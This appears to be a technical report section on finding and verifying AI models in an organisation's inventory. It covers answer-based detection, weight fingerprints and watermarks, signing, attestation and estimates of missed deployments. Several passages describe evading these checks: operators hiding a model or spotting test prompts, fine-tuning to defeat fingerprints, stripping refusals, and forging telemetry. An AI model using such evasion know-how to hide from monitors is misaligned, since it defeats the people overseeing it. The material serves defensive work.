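IRIS uses this approach. When 30% of requests went to a second model, 80 requests were enough to detect it 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. That average leaves out 54 of the 272 model pairs because their answers were too similar. The formula also assumes that the router chooses at random. Many routers send easy questions to a cheap model and hard questions to an expensive one, so requests for random digits might all go to the cheap model. The insurer should test such a server with both easy and hard questions and list every model it finds in the register.

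### When the operator is hiding the model

Most results so far come from operators who weren't trying to evade the test. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Stemma against operators who were, and Nikolić and colleagues left evasion to later work.

Hu and colleagues tested whether operators with three levels of knowledge could evade LLMPrint. An operator who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely. One who knew the method and its settings but not the word pairs was much less successful, and one who knew only the general idea almost never escaped. In a separate test, a prompt-injection filter blocked about a fifth of the prompts. With the remaining prompts, LLMPrint still identified 92% of fine-tuned versions, compared with 94% without the filter.

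LINEUP's detection rate on local models fell from 90% to 78% against operators who knew how it scored answers. A variant that compares answers in more than one way still detected every case.

Operators may also notice that someone is testing them. A simple classifier recognized 98% of test questions of several common kinds, including requests for random numbers, and wrongly flagged 1% of real users' requests. LINEUP avoids this problem because it uses the ordinary turns of a conversation. If the insurer suspects the contractor of theft, it should use ordinary claims questions where the test allows, keep any special prompts secret, and write new ones for each investigation.

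## Identifying a model from its weights: hashes, fingerprints and watermarks

Suppose the contractor hands over a copy of the server's disk, which holds one model, a five-gigabyte GGUF file. The insurer's claims version, which the team suspects is the source, is 16 gigabytes. The team can now compare the two sets of weights instead of judging the model by its answers.

### What a file hash can settle

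The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, and the chance that two different files share the same string by accident is negligible. A program that reads a gigabyte a second can hash the contractor's file in five seconds and a 140-gigabyte model in a little over two minutes, without loading either model. If the hash matches the registered one, the file is the registered version, whatever its name.

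Changing a single bit gives a file a completely different hash, so even harmless changes break the match. Converting the claims version from safetensors to GGUF, correcting a typo in its header or quantizing it to fit on a laptop would change its hash. The contractor's file is less than a third of the size of the registered one, so the hashes had to differ, and the mismatch is no evidence that the models are unrelated.

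Hashing each tensor separately helps a little. A safetensors header gives the position of every tensor, so a tool can hash them one at a time. These hashes stay the same when the header changes or the file is split into standard parts. They can also show a partial match when fine-tuning has changed only some of the tensors. They no longer match after quantization, which rewrites nearly all the weights.

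The insurer can record a hash for every conversion its own staff make, but not for conversions it doesn't know about. Even two versions of the same quantization tool may produce different files from the same model. A register therefore also needs an approximate identifier that stays nearly the same when much of the file changes.

### A fingerprint from the weights alone

A model fingerprint is a feature that a model already has and passes on to its descendants. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, take theirs from the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. Every layer has a table of query weights, *Q*, and a table of key weights, *K*. SELF works in four steps:

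1. For each of the first eight layers, it computes two products, *QK*ᵀ and *Q*ᵀ*K*, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.
2. It takes the 256 largest singular values of *QK*ᵀ, which measure how strongly a table of numbers stretches space in its main directions. It also takes the 256 largest eigenvalues of *Q*ᵀ*K*, which are the factors by which a table scales the directions it doesn't turn.
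3. It rescales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1.
4. It subtracts one model's numbers from the other's and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs. A total below 24 counts as a match.

The fingerprint has 8 × 2 × 256 = 4,096 numbers, which fit in about 16 kilobytes.

The products matter because some changes to the weights alter almost every number in a file without changing the model's answers. Doubling every number in *Q* and halving every number in *K*, for instance, leaves both products unchanged, and more complicated changes can cancel out in a similar way. Reordering rows and columns changes *QK*ᵀ but not its singular values. A table with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values of 3 and 1, and swapping its rows doesn't change them. When Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of change to a small model, its fingerprint moved by less than 0.03.

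Small changes to the weights have a small effect as well, since no singular value can move further than the largest singular value of the change itself. The distances from Meta's Llama 2 7B show how this works in practice:

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Distance |
|---|---:|
| The same model quantized to 4 bits | 0.02 |
| Meta's chat version | 0.8 |
| Llemma, fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 12.7 |
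| A version cut down to 1.3 billion weights | 23.3 |
| Mistral 7B, unrelated | 34.5 |
| MPT-7B, unrelated | 44.6 |

The cut-down version only just counts as a relative. It had lost most of its weights, and further training brought it back to 16.8.

On a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, SELF was right 99.6% of the time. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, it found 97.9% of related models. At that rate, comparing an unrelated file with 100 reference models would produce about one false match. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy on this benchmark, so results elsewhere may be slightly worse.

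SELF missed a model whose makers had mixed in only a little of TinyLlama's weights. It also can't detect when a model was trained on another model's outputs without inheriting its weights. For example, FuseLLM-7B started as Llama 2 and was then trained on the outputs of two other models. SELF placed it at a distance of 0.4 from Llama 2, but 45 and 56 from the other two. This is often the right result for a register. SELF placed three of DeepSeek's small R1 models within 5 of the Qwen and Llama models they started from, so the register would list the correct parent for each.

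Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 to change its fingerprint. The distance was still below 17 when the model became too poor to be useful.

### Fingerprints from a model at work

Other methods run the model and record what happens inside it. As a text passes through a model, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the fingerprint is a record of how the hidden state moves from layer to layer. The method, TrFP, feeds in 200 prompts and calculates three quantities at every layer. If *h*₀ is the hidden state at the start and *h*ₗ is the hidden state on reaching layer *l*, they are:

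- the relative size of the update, *r*ₗ = |*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ| ÷ |*h*ₗ|
- the change in that size since the previous layer, *r*ₗ − *r*ₗ₋₁
- the total distance from the start, |*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*₀|

The vertical bars mean the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. If a hidden state has length 50 and the layer moves it by 10, the relative update is 0.2. If the previous layer's relative update was 0.5, the change is −0.3.

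TrFP subtracts the average across prompts, puts the three quantities on a common scale and gives each pair of models a similarity between −1 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match. Lengths don't depend on the order of the numbers in a list, so reordering the weights makes almost no difference. TrFP can also compare models with different numbers of layers by matching layers at the same relative depth.

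Fine-tuned models had a TrFP similarity above 0.99 to their parents, pruned ones at least 0.88, quantized ones at least 0.82 and a merged one about 0.8. The owner has to keep the prompts secret, because when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to evade TrFP, the similarity fell close to −1 on the prompts used in the attack but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private prompts.

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) identify a model by how it reacts to requests it should refuse. At each layer, they average the hidden states for a set of harmful prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones and scale the difference to length 1. They then average these vectors over the middle 90% of layers to get the fingerprint, called a refusal vector. Quantized models had similarity scores of at least 0.96 with their parents, and merged models scored between 0.66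 and 0.79. A pruned Llama model scored about 0.3 against its relatives.

| | SELF | TrFP | Refusal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team needs | The weights | A running copy whose hidden states it can read | A running copy whose hidden states it can read |
| Main test | 65 models in seven families | 56 models in seven families | 76 models in six families |
| Relatives found | 97.9% | 98 of 98 pairs | 76 of 76 |
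| False matches | 1%, set in advance | 0 of 672 pairs | 0 of 28 pairs, in a separate test |
| Main weakness | Lightly merged models | Prompts that leak | Heavy pruning; removal of safety training |

None of the three studies tested either of the other two methods, so the table doesn't rank them. TrFP made no false matches in 672 pairs, which is encouraging, but the pairs all come from the same seven families, so they count for much less than 672 separate tests. Xu and Sheng's 76 correct answers came from a test that always picked the closest of six families. They suggest labeling a model "Unknown" if no family scores above 0.2, and the 28 pairs of independently trained models all scored below 0.04.

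The difference between picking the closest family and applying a threshold explains why results for REEF, an older method that compares hidden states directly, seem to conflict. Xu and Sheng report that REEF always identified the right family, but in the test by Tang and colleagues, it classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. REEF gives high scores to almost every pair and usually the highest to true relatives. One reason for the high scores is that models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. Another is that the usual measure gives high scores even to random numbers. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, two random sets get a similarity of 0.976 out of 1. An inventory will turn up models from families that aren't in the register, so a buyer should ask for the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

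### Why a family match may not be enough

In the insurer's case, SELF gives a distance of 0.7 between the contractor's file and the claims version, so the two are clearly related. But the claims version is a fine-tuned copy of a public model, and the file's distance from that model is 0.6. The contractor could have legally downloaded and fine-tuned the public model instead of the claims version. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, several fine-tuned models from different developers were within 1.3 of their common parent.

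The same match would be strong evidence of copying if the insurer had trained its model from scratch and never released it. For a descendant of a public model, the match does little more than identify the parent to record in the register.

A weight fingerprint can also miss important changes, such as the removal of a model's refusals. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and a version with the refusals removed are both 0.633 from the base model, so this distance doesn't distinguish them. Refusal vectors are more sensitive to the change, and two Llama models without their safety training scored 0.47 and 0.50. Xu and Sheng suggest treating such middling scores as a sign of tampering. However, a small DeepSeek model built on Llama scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against most of its relatives, so a middling score justifies testing the model's refusals but doesn't prove that anyone removed them.

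The insurer can distinguish its version from other models derived from the same public model only if its version has a feature the others lack, and it can add that feature itself.

### How a weight watermark works

A weight watermark is a mark that an owner deliberately embeds in a model's weights. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the basic method for image-recognition networks. The owner chooses a string of bits and a secret key, which is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in that bit's row and adds up the results:

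*s*ⱼ = *X*ⱼ₁*w*₁ + *X*ⱼ₂*w*₂ + …

Here *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the weights, and *X*ⱼ₁, *X*ⱼ₂, … are the entries in row *j* of the key. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

For a model with only three weights, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, a key row of (1, −1, 2) gives a sum of 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the bit is 1. If the next row is (−1, 1, 1), the sum is −0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.6, so the bit is 0.

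In an unmarked model, the bits come out more or less at random. To write a chosen string, the owner adds a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = task loss + λ × watermark loss

The watermark loss is high when the sums have the wrong signs, and λ sets how much this loss counts in training. Training then shifts many weights slightly until the sums give the right bits. This does little harm because networks usually have far more weights than their task requires. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports that the mark had no significant effect on an image classifier's accuracy and was robust to pruning.

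### How often an unrelated model matches

Suppose the insurer uses a 64-bit mark and accepts a match if at least 56 bits are correct. For an unrelated model, each bit is like a coin toss. If C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64, the chance of a false match is:

[C(64, 56) + C(64, 57) + … + C(64, 64)] ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

The chance of a false match when checking one file for one mark is about one in 3.6 billion. If the insurer checked 2,000 files for 50 different marks, the chance of at least one false match would be about one in 36,000.

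The calculation assumes that the owner chose the key and the bits before seeing the suspect model. Anyone who chooses them afterwards can make any model match. An owner who expects a dispute should therefore leave a dated hash of the key and the bits with someone independent.

Short marks are much weaker. An unrelated model has a 3.5% chance (9 in 256) of matching at least seven bits of an eight-bit mark.

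A watermark can have a low chance of a false match and still be easy to remove. The false-match probability is calculated for models that never had the mark, so it doesn't measure how many bits survive when a marked model is changed. If fine-tuning leaves each bit with a 90% chance of being correct, and the bits are independent, the 56-bit test identifies the model 81% of the time. If that chance drops to 75%, the test identifies it only about 1% of the time, although the false-match probability is still 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

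### How well the marks survive

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers have extended weight watermarks from earlier networks to language models. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents a method that gives every customer a differently marked copy. It works on models in which a router sends each token to a few of many "experts", blocks of weights that specialize. The mark is a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values. A secret phrase for each position makes the router choose particular experts, and these choices reveal the code. The owner can also read the code directly from the attention weights.

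Preparing the marks took one to two hours on a single GPU for two of the models, and each new copy then took a few seconds. The insurer could give each department its own marked copy, so that a stray copy could be traced to the department it came from. Each marked copy would have its own file hash, so the register would have to list every hash.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, instead read the bits from the hidden state, in directions that matter to the model's performance and change little under compression. The table shows how much of each mark survived across five models:

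| Change to the model | Liu and colleagues: code positions recovered | Ding and colleagues: bits recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | At least 98% | 87.5–100% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 100% from the weights | 87.5–100% |
| Pruning | 69–77% from the router's choices, 100% from the weights | 87.5–100% |
| Distillation | Not tested | 62.5–100% |

Liu and colleagues tested pruning by removing a quarter of the experts in the marked layers. Their fine-tuning test was mild, with 300 steps of two examples each. The test of SELF on Llemma, which had 700 billion tokens of extra training, was far harder, so the table doesn't show that watermarks survive fine-tuning better than fingerprints do.

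Ding and colleagues' percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests eight-bit marks. If so, their weakest result, 62.5%, is five correct bits out of eight, and an unrelated model would do at least that well 36% of the time. They also calculate a score from how far the sums are from zero, which contains more information than the signs alone, but it would need a separate threshold for each model, since an unmarked Qwen model scored 1.37 and a marked DeepSeek model scored 0.66 after fine-tuning. Longer marks could make chance matches less likely, but at 32 or 64 bits the marked model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so Ding and colleagues recommend 16.

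Merging does more damage to watermarks. When several customers average their copies, the result contains a mixture of their codes. With their standard code and 100 customers, Liu and colleagues could still identify at least one participant in groups of up to 30. With 10,000 customers, the limit was five. *MarkTune* (2025) tests a watermark that the owner trains into the weights and detects in the model's output text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 96% to 75% after quantization, to 84% after pruning and to 58% after merging with another model.

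Other methods have similarly good results. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, report that fewer than 1.21% of bits were wrong, which is less than one bit in a 64-bit mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% detection after pruning a tenth of the model. All these rates come from the methods' own developers, so the insurer should first test a mark against the fine-tuning and quantization its engineers use.

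### From ownership disputes to an inventory

Researchers designed most of these methods for ownership disputes, which involve one suspect file, one claimed parent and an owner willing to spend days on the case. An inventory covers thousands of files, most of them copies of public models. The insurer should therefore hash every weights file it finds and compute a weight fingerprint only for files whose hashes match nothing. Watermarks help only if the insurer adds them before a model spreads, so they are worth the effort for the few models whose theft would be costly. They can't help identify a copy of the claims version that left before the insurer marked it.

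All these tests need the weights, usually from a file that a disk search has already found. If someone has deleted or encrypted the file, the team may be able to recover the weights from the memory of a running process. A hash of that memory often won't match any known hash, because an inference server may arrange the weights differently. SELF should still work if a specialist can pick out the query and key weights. If the team can only send requests to a server, it has to go back to comparing answers.

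The tests also need reference fingerprints. The insurer can compute these for the models in its register and for a few hundred popular public ones. A TrFP fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes even for a model with a trillion weights, so storage is not a problem. It is harder to identify a private model that an employee brings from a former employer, because the insurer has no copy to compare it with. The former employer could supply a SELF fingerprint without handing over the weights, but for TrFP it would also have to share its secret prompts.

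If the closest reference is at a SELF distance of 47, the team should record the parent model as "unknown". This doesn't mean that the model is new or that its owner has done nothing wrong. The team should give the model a provisional entry with its hash, its fingerprint, and the architecture and number of weights from the file's header. A quantized copy that later turns up on another machine will then match the entry, even if the model's origin is still unknown.

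If the owner says the model is original work, the team can check the accelerator ledger and the cloud bills for the months in question, because training even a fairly small language model from scratch often takes thousands of GPU-hours. If neither shows the training, the owner should be able to say where it took place.

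## Allowing only known models to run

Every method so far looks for models that someone has already stored or started. An organization can also work the other way round and refuse to run a model until it is in the register. At the insurer, a new version of the claims model would go through five steps:

1. The training job signs the finished files.
2. The job uploads them to a controlled model store, which accepts only signed models and creates a register entry for each.
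3. When someone starts a container that uses the model, the container platform checks the signature.
4. The scheduler assigns a GPU only to jobs that give an identifier from the register.
5. The firewall lets the container connect only to the model store and the claims database.

A model that arrives on a portable drive should fail at step 3. If someone gets around that check, steps 4 and 5 still limit what they can do with the model.

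### Signing a model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest. One signature can cover the weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets.

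A thief who copies a private key can sign anything with it, so keeping one for years is risky. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training job instead log in under its own identity and get a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a record of every signing that others can inspect. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the log will show it. Companies that don't want a public record of their signings can run a private version of the service.

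A valid signature shows that a particular identity signed these exact files. It doesn't show that the model is safe or accurate, or that the signer had any right to it. A thief can sign a stolen model with a genuine certificate. The insurer therefore has to decide whose signatures it accepts, and someone other than the model's owner should compare the model's weight fingerprint with those of known models before approving it. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif adds that signing the files doesn't cover the model's answers or the origin of its training data.

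Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its file hash, so its existing signature is no longer valid. Each new version needs a new signature, and the signing job can add the version's hash, parent model and owner to the register.

Model signing is still fairly new. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalog and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels that release of the software "alpha". The insurer will probably download many models that have no signature, so it should check each one once and sign its own copy.

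### Checking the signature at startup

Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running containers, can send every request to start a container to a program that accepts or rejects it. The usual rule checks the signature on the container image. That isn't enough for models, because the weights are often stored outside the image, and an approved image of vLLM, a program for running language models, can load any compatible weights.

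The startup check therefore has to cover the weights too. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes more than two minutes, which delays the extra copies the platform starts when demand rises. Instead of hashing at every startup, the insurer can verify each model when it enters the store, give containers read-only access and block them from loading weights from anywhere else.

At first, the check should only record what it would have rejected. Suppose seven containers at the insurer run an inference server and three of them fail the check. The team can treat those three as findings and locate their owners before it starts blocking anything. Otherwise, the team may discover a forgotten server only after blocking it leaves the claims department unable to open its mail.

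A startup check has no effect on servers that are already running, so a server whose approval has expired may keep running until someone restarts it. The platform should therefore compare running containers with the register every day. It can then warn the owner and stop the server if nobody renews the approval. This should work well against forgotten deployments, because they have no one to renew their approval.

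### Restricting accelerators and outgoing connections

Cloud customers can block their accounts from starting particular types of machine. If the insurer blocked GPU machines in all but two approved accounts, an intruder with credentials for another account couldn't start one. The intruder might still be able to call hosted models, which need separate permissions.

The insurer can close direct logins to its own servers so that all GPU work goes through the scheduler. The engineer who used 22 GPU-hours outside the scheduler would then have had to submit a job. Like the ledger, this rule does not catch unapproved work inside an approved job or small models on ordinary processors.

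A firewall that allows outgoing connections only to approved destinations stops private relays, which a firewall that only blocks known AI services can miss. Allowing only approved destinations is practical for servers, which usually need few connections, but much harder for laptops, whose users may visit hundreds of sites a week. It also fails if an approved service can forward requests to a model.

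The insurer can also send all calls to hosted models through one gateway and give each program a key only after someone registers it. Developers then have a practical reason to register their programs.

### Attestation

An administrator can switch off most of these checks. Attestation makes that harder because the evidence comes from the hardware. On a server that supports it, it works roughly as follows:

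1. At startup, the firmware hashes the next program before running it, and the chip adds the hash to a protected record.
2. Each program does the same for the next one, up to the operating system and, if the company sets it up this way, the inference server.
3. A checking program on another machine sends a random number.
4. The chip signs the record and the random number with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
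5. The checking program verifies the signature and compares the record with approved values.

Software can add to the record but can't rewrite it:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. GPUs that support attestation produce a separate statement about their own firmware and settings, so the checking program needs both statements. The security team should run this program on a machine that the server's administrators don't control.

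If the record covers only the firmware, the operating system and vLLM, an administrator can restart vLLM with a different model and the attestation will still match the approved values. The change is detectable only if the approved server program hashes the weights each time it loads a model, adds the hash to the record and has no other way of loading weights. The checking program must also request a new attestation periodically, because an attestation doesn't cover models loaded after it was made.

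Attestation can also protect against theft. If the insurer encrypts its weights and releases the key only to machines with an approved record, a copied file is useless without the key.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes the main limits. The company has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and how they manage keys. Protection against sophisticated physical attacks is usually limited, and current systems are generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Attestation also doesn't help on a server that never takes part, so the model store should send weights only to machines with a valid statement.

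### Readings an administrator can't forge

The GPU ledger and the training detectors depend on telemetry, which software on the server collects. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a tenant, who controls only their own programs, and an operator, who controls the whole machine. An engineer who submits jobs through the scheduler is in the tenant's position and can't alter readings that the operating system collects. An administrator can, and for that case Rahman and Tajdari call for three safeguards:

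- The monitor has to read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter, such as protected GPU firmware.
- The hardware has to sign the readings together with a fresh random number, so that nobody can change them on the way or replay old ones.
- The monitoring software needs attestation too, or the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

A valid hardware signature doesn't prove that the readings are true, because the administrator's software could invent the numbers before the hardware signs them. Rahman and Tajdari present these safeguards as requirements for future systems and did not build them. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a current probe that avoids the server's software altogether, but they expect such probes to need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

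### Checking that answers came from the declared model

Organizations can also check a server by testing its answers against the model in the register. The methods here, unlike the statistical tests described earlier, use extra information from the server, such as its random numbers or a cryptographic proof.

Simply running the request again doesn't work, because small rounding differences can change a word and everything after it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely token. Their own method uses the fact that a model's random choices come from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. If the server and the checker use the same seed, the checker can calculate which token the model should have chosen at each point. Each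 candidate token gets a score:

score = model's preference for the token + temperature × random number

The checker subtracts the score of the server's token from the highest score. Suppose "approve" scores 7.2 and "reject" scores 7.1. If the server wrote "reject", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. A gap of 4 would be suspicious. More than 98% of tokens match exactly on an honest server, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

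With 300 tokens, this method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Small changes were harder to detect when the server and the checker had different GPUs. The server does no extra work, and the checker can process a finished answer several times faster than the server wrote it. The insurer has the weights of its own models, so it could check 1% of its requests with less than 1% extra computing.

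*TOPLOC* (2025) instead has the server save a 258-byte record of the model's internal numbers for every 32 tokens. It reports no false positives or negatives in its tests, which included changes of precision. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the result for precision, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect quantization. They also point out that such a record shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model generated it.

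Both methods need the weights, which the insurer doesn't have for most hosted models. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose random audits. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, then asks the provider to prove how closely some of its calculations match those of the declared model. If the provider substitutes another model for a share α of requests, and an audit recognizes a substituted request with probability *d*, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it is:

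audits = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − α × *d*)

In Guo and colleagues' tests, *d* was 42% to 99% for a smaller model and 1.3% to 10.3% for the same model at 8-bit precision. If a provider used a smaller model for a tenth of requests and *d* was 42%, about 70 audits would be enough. If *d* was 1.3%, it would take about 2,300 audits. They saw no false alarms in thousands of honest requests and estimated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 using a statistical model of rare events. Their prototype ran the audits inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so it depends on trusting the chip.

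Cryptographic proofs don't require that trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that an answer came from it, without revealing the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) is a similar system for open-weight models. Both replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which slightly changes its answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the usual arithmetic and proves a random sample of the work. The table compares the four. FlashProve's overhead comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and its other figures come from Solberg.

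| | Extra work for the provider | Tokens for which the model's top choice changes | Main gap |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Up to about 1% of throughput, plus 400–900 times the normal running time for each audited request | None | Can miss occasional substitutions |
| Anthropic | 70–95 times the normal work | 7–9% | By default, a proof covers one token |
| Solberg | 41–50 times the normal running time | 11–18% | About 19,000 proofs would reveal private weights |
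| Song | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof on a model with 0.6 billion weights | None | By default, accepts answers with just under half of the work wrong |

Song's method wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows of calculation, but its default threshold is loose enough to partly defeat the method's purpose. A stricter threshold of 10% would need about 6.6 times as many samples.

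A small user could afford these proofs despite their high overheads. Solberg's proof for a request of 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-weight model took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for 18,000 calls a month would cost about $1,150. *Maverick* (2026) has the client do the checking, which avoids the extra work on the server but used up to 7 gigabytes of the client's memory in the paper's tests.

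Honest providers can also fail a check, because they often don't document their settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tests for substitution in hosted services, allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for each honest service. A company that checked 50 honest services could therefore expect as many as five false alarms.

All these methods check entries already in the register. A server can use the declared model to answer every question that checks its claims while running a second model for someone else, so the team still needs the searches and the GPU ledger.

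### What the restrictions cost, and what they don't reach

Allowing only known models to run burdens research teams most. If ten researchers each produce 12 model files a week and every file needs a 15-minute review, the reviews take 30 hours a week, and the researchers will soon look for ways to avoid them. It is better to give researchers a separate area with no customer data, where software signs and registers each file automatically when a researcher saves it. The signature then means only that the model is known, so a person reviews the model before it moves to a server that customers or claims staff use.

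Exceptions also accumulate. For example, someone may turn off the check for a server that has to go live the same night the signing service is down. At four exceptions a month, the insurer would have 96 after two years if none expired, but about 12 at a time if each lasted 90 days. An exception should cover one file hash, because an exception for a whole folder or machine also allows any file added there later.

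The restrictions don't cover the analyst's home computer, a chatbot on her phone, or models inside services that the insurer buys. If a supplier adds a model to software the insurer already uses, there may be no new file to sign and no new connection to block. Contracts can require suppliers to declare such models, but this has the same weaknesses as other self-reporting.

### Do bans push AI use out of sight?

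Some evidence supports Canale and Soulis's argument that blocking tools pushes people toward personal devices. The Gloucestershire Police case fits it, as does the Melbourne and KPMG survey, in which conduct such as uploading company information was more common under a ban (67%) than under a guiding policy (56%). An employer whose network logs used to record such use may have no record of it once people switch to personal devices.

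A ban may still reduce the total number of employees who break the rules, even if a larger share of AI users break them. The survey percentages probably cover only employees who use AI at work. Suppose 60 of every 100 employees use it under a guiding policy and only 30 do under a ban. Then about 34 people (56% of 60) would break the rules under the guiding policy, and about 20 (67% of 30) would under the ban. The 60 and 30 are invented, but they show why the survey can't settle the question. Only about one in ten UK workers told Deloitte they had used a banned or disapproved tool, which also suggests that most people respect a clear rule.

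This evidence is mostly about people using chatbots, so we can infer little from it about restrictions on servers. An employee can move a chatbot conversation to a phone in seconds, but moving a 140-gigabyte model is harder because it won't run on a phone, and someone who rents a GPU machine privately still has to get the weights and the company's data onto it. The insurer can therefore be strict about its servers, accelerators and valuable weights without driving much ordinary use elsewhere. For laptops, it makes more sense to offer a good approved tool, register new tools quickly and block only services that pose a serious risk to customer data.

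The insurer could test this policy by blocking unapproved chatbots in one office before the others. An anonymous survey in each office, before and after the change, would be a better measure of whether the block worked than a drop in network traffic, because people might have moved to their phones.

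## Measuring what the inventory misses, including disguised deployments

If the insurer finds 45 unregistered models, it still doesn't know whether five more remain or 50. It can estimate the number by planting test models, by comparing the results of two searches, or by adding up the spending and GPU-hours that nobody can explain.

### Planting test models

Someone outside the search team sets up 30 harmless model instances around the company and keeps a private list of them. The usual searches then run for a month. If they find 27 of the 30, estimated recall is 27 ÷ 30 = 90%. With only 30 planted instances, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 73% to 98%. The 45 real instances found would then imply a total of 50, but the total could be anywhere from 46 to 62.

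Even if the insurer found every model it planted, it would have to plant at least 59 to be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%.

The result applies only to models like the planted ones. Suppose 10 of the 30 planted models imitate forgotten servers, 10 imitate employees' private models and 10 are disguised, and the three that the searches missed are all disguised. Recall for disguised models is then 70%, with an interval from 35% to 93%. Testers also can't plant models with disguises they haven't thought of. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates varied widely between disguises, so finding models with one disguise is weak evidence that the searches would find models with another.

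Testers should choose the machines at random, since they might otherwise pick convenient ones that the searches already cover well. The searchers shouldn't know when the test is running. Each planted model also needs an expiry date so that the test doesn't leave forgotten servers behind. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI began adding automated probes that regularly test whether its security controls are working.

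### Comparing two searches

Suppose a network scan finds 120 unregistered models and a disk search finds 90, with 60 in both. The network scan found 60 of the disk search's 90 models, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the unregistered models in the company, the total is:

120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

Together, the searches found 150 different models, so about 30 are still missing. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly corrected version of this formula and a way to calculate its uncertainty. Here the 95% interval for the total is roughly 161 to 198, so between 11 and 48 models are missing.

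The method dates from the 1890s, when a Danish scientist used it to count fish in a fjord. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, tried it on deaths from workplace injuries in Norway. The labor inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths over four years and the mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. Another pair of registers gave 265. All four available registers combined contained 246 deaths. The estimates are close to this count, which is encouraging, but the count is a minimum because some deaths could be missing from all four registers.

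The formula works only if the searches are independent, meaning that a model's chance of turning up in one doesn't depend on whether it turned up in the other. Suppose the company has 200 unregistered models. Half are easy to find, and each search finds 90% of them. The other half are hard to find, and each search finds 10%. Each search then finds 100 models, with 82 in both, and the estimate is 100 × 100 ÷ 82 ≈ 122. The searches found 118 different models between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about four, when they actually missed 82.

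People who hide a model usually try to hide it from every search, so the estimate leaves out most disguised deployments.

Tips between teams cause the same error. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman et al., 2014) shows that estimates can be seriously biased when one source refers cases to another. If the disk team found 20 of the 60 shared models only because the network team told it where to look, removing those 20 leaves the disk team with 70 models, 40 of them shared. The estimated total rises to 120 × 70 ÷ 40 = 210, and the estimated number missing doubles to 60.

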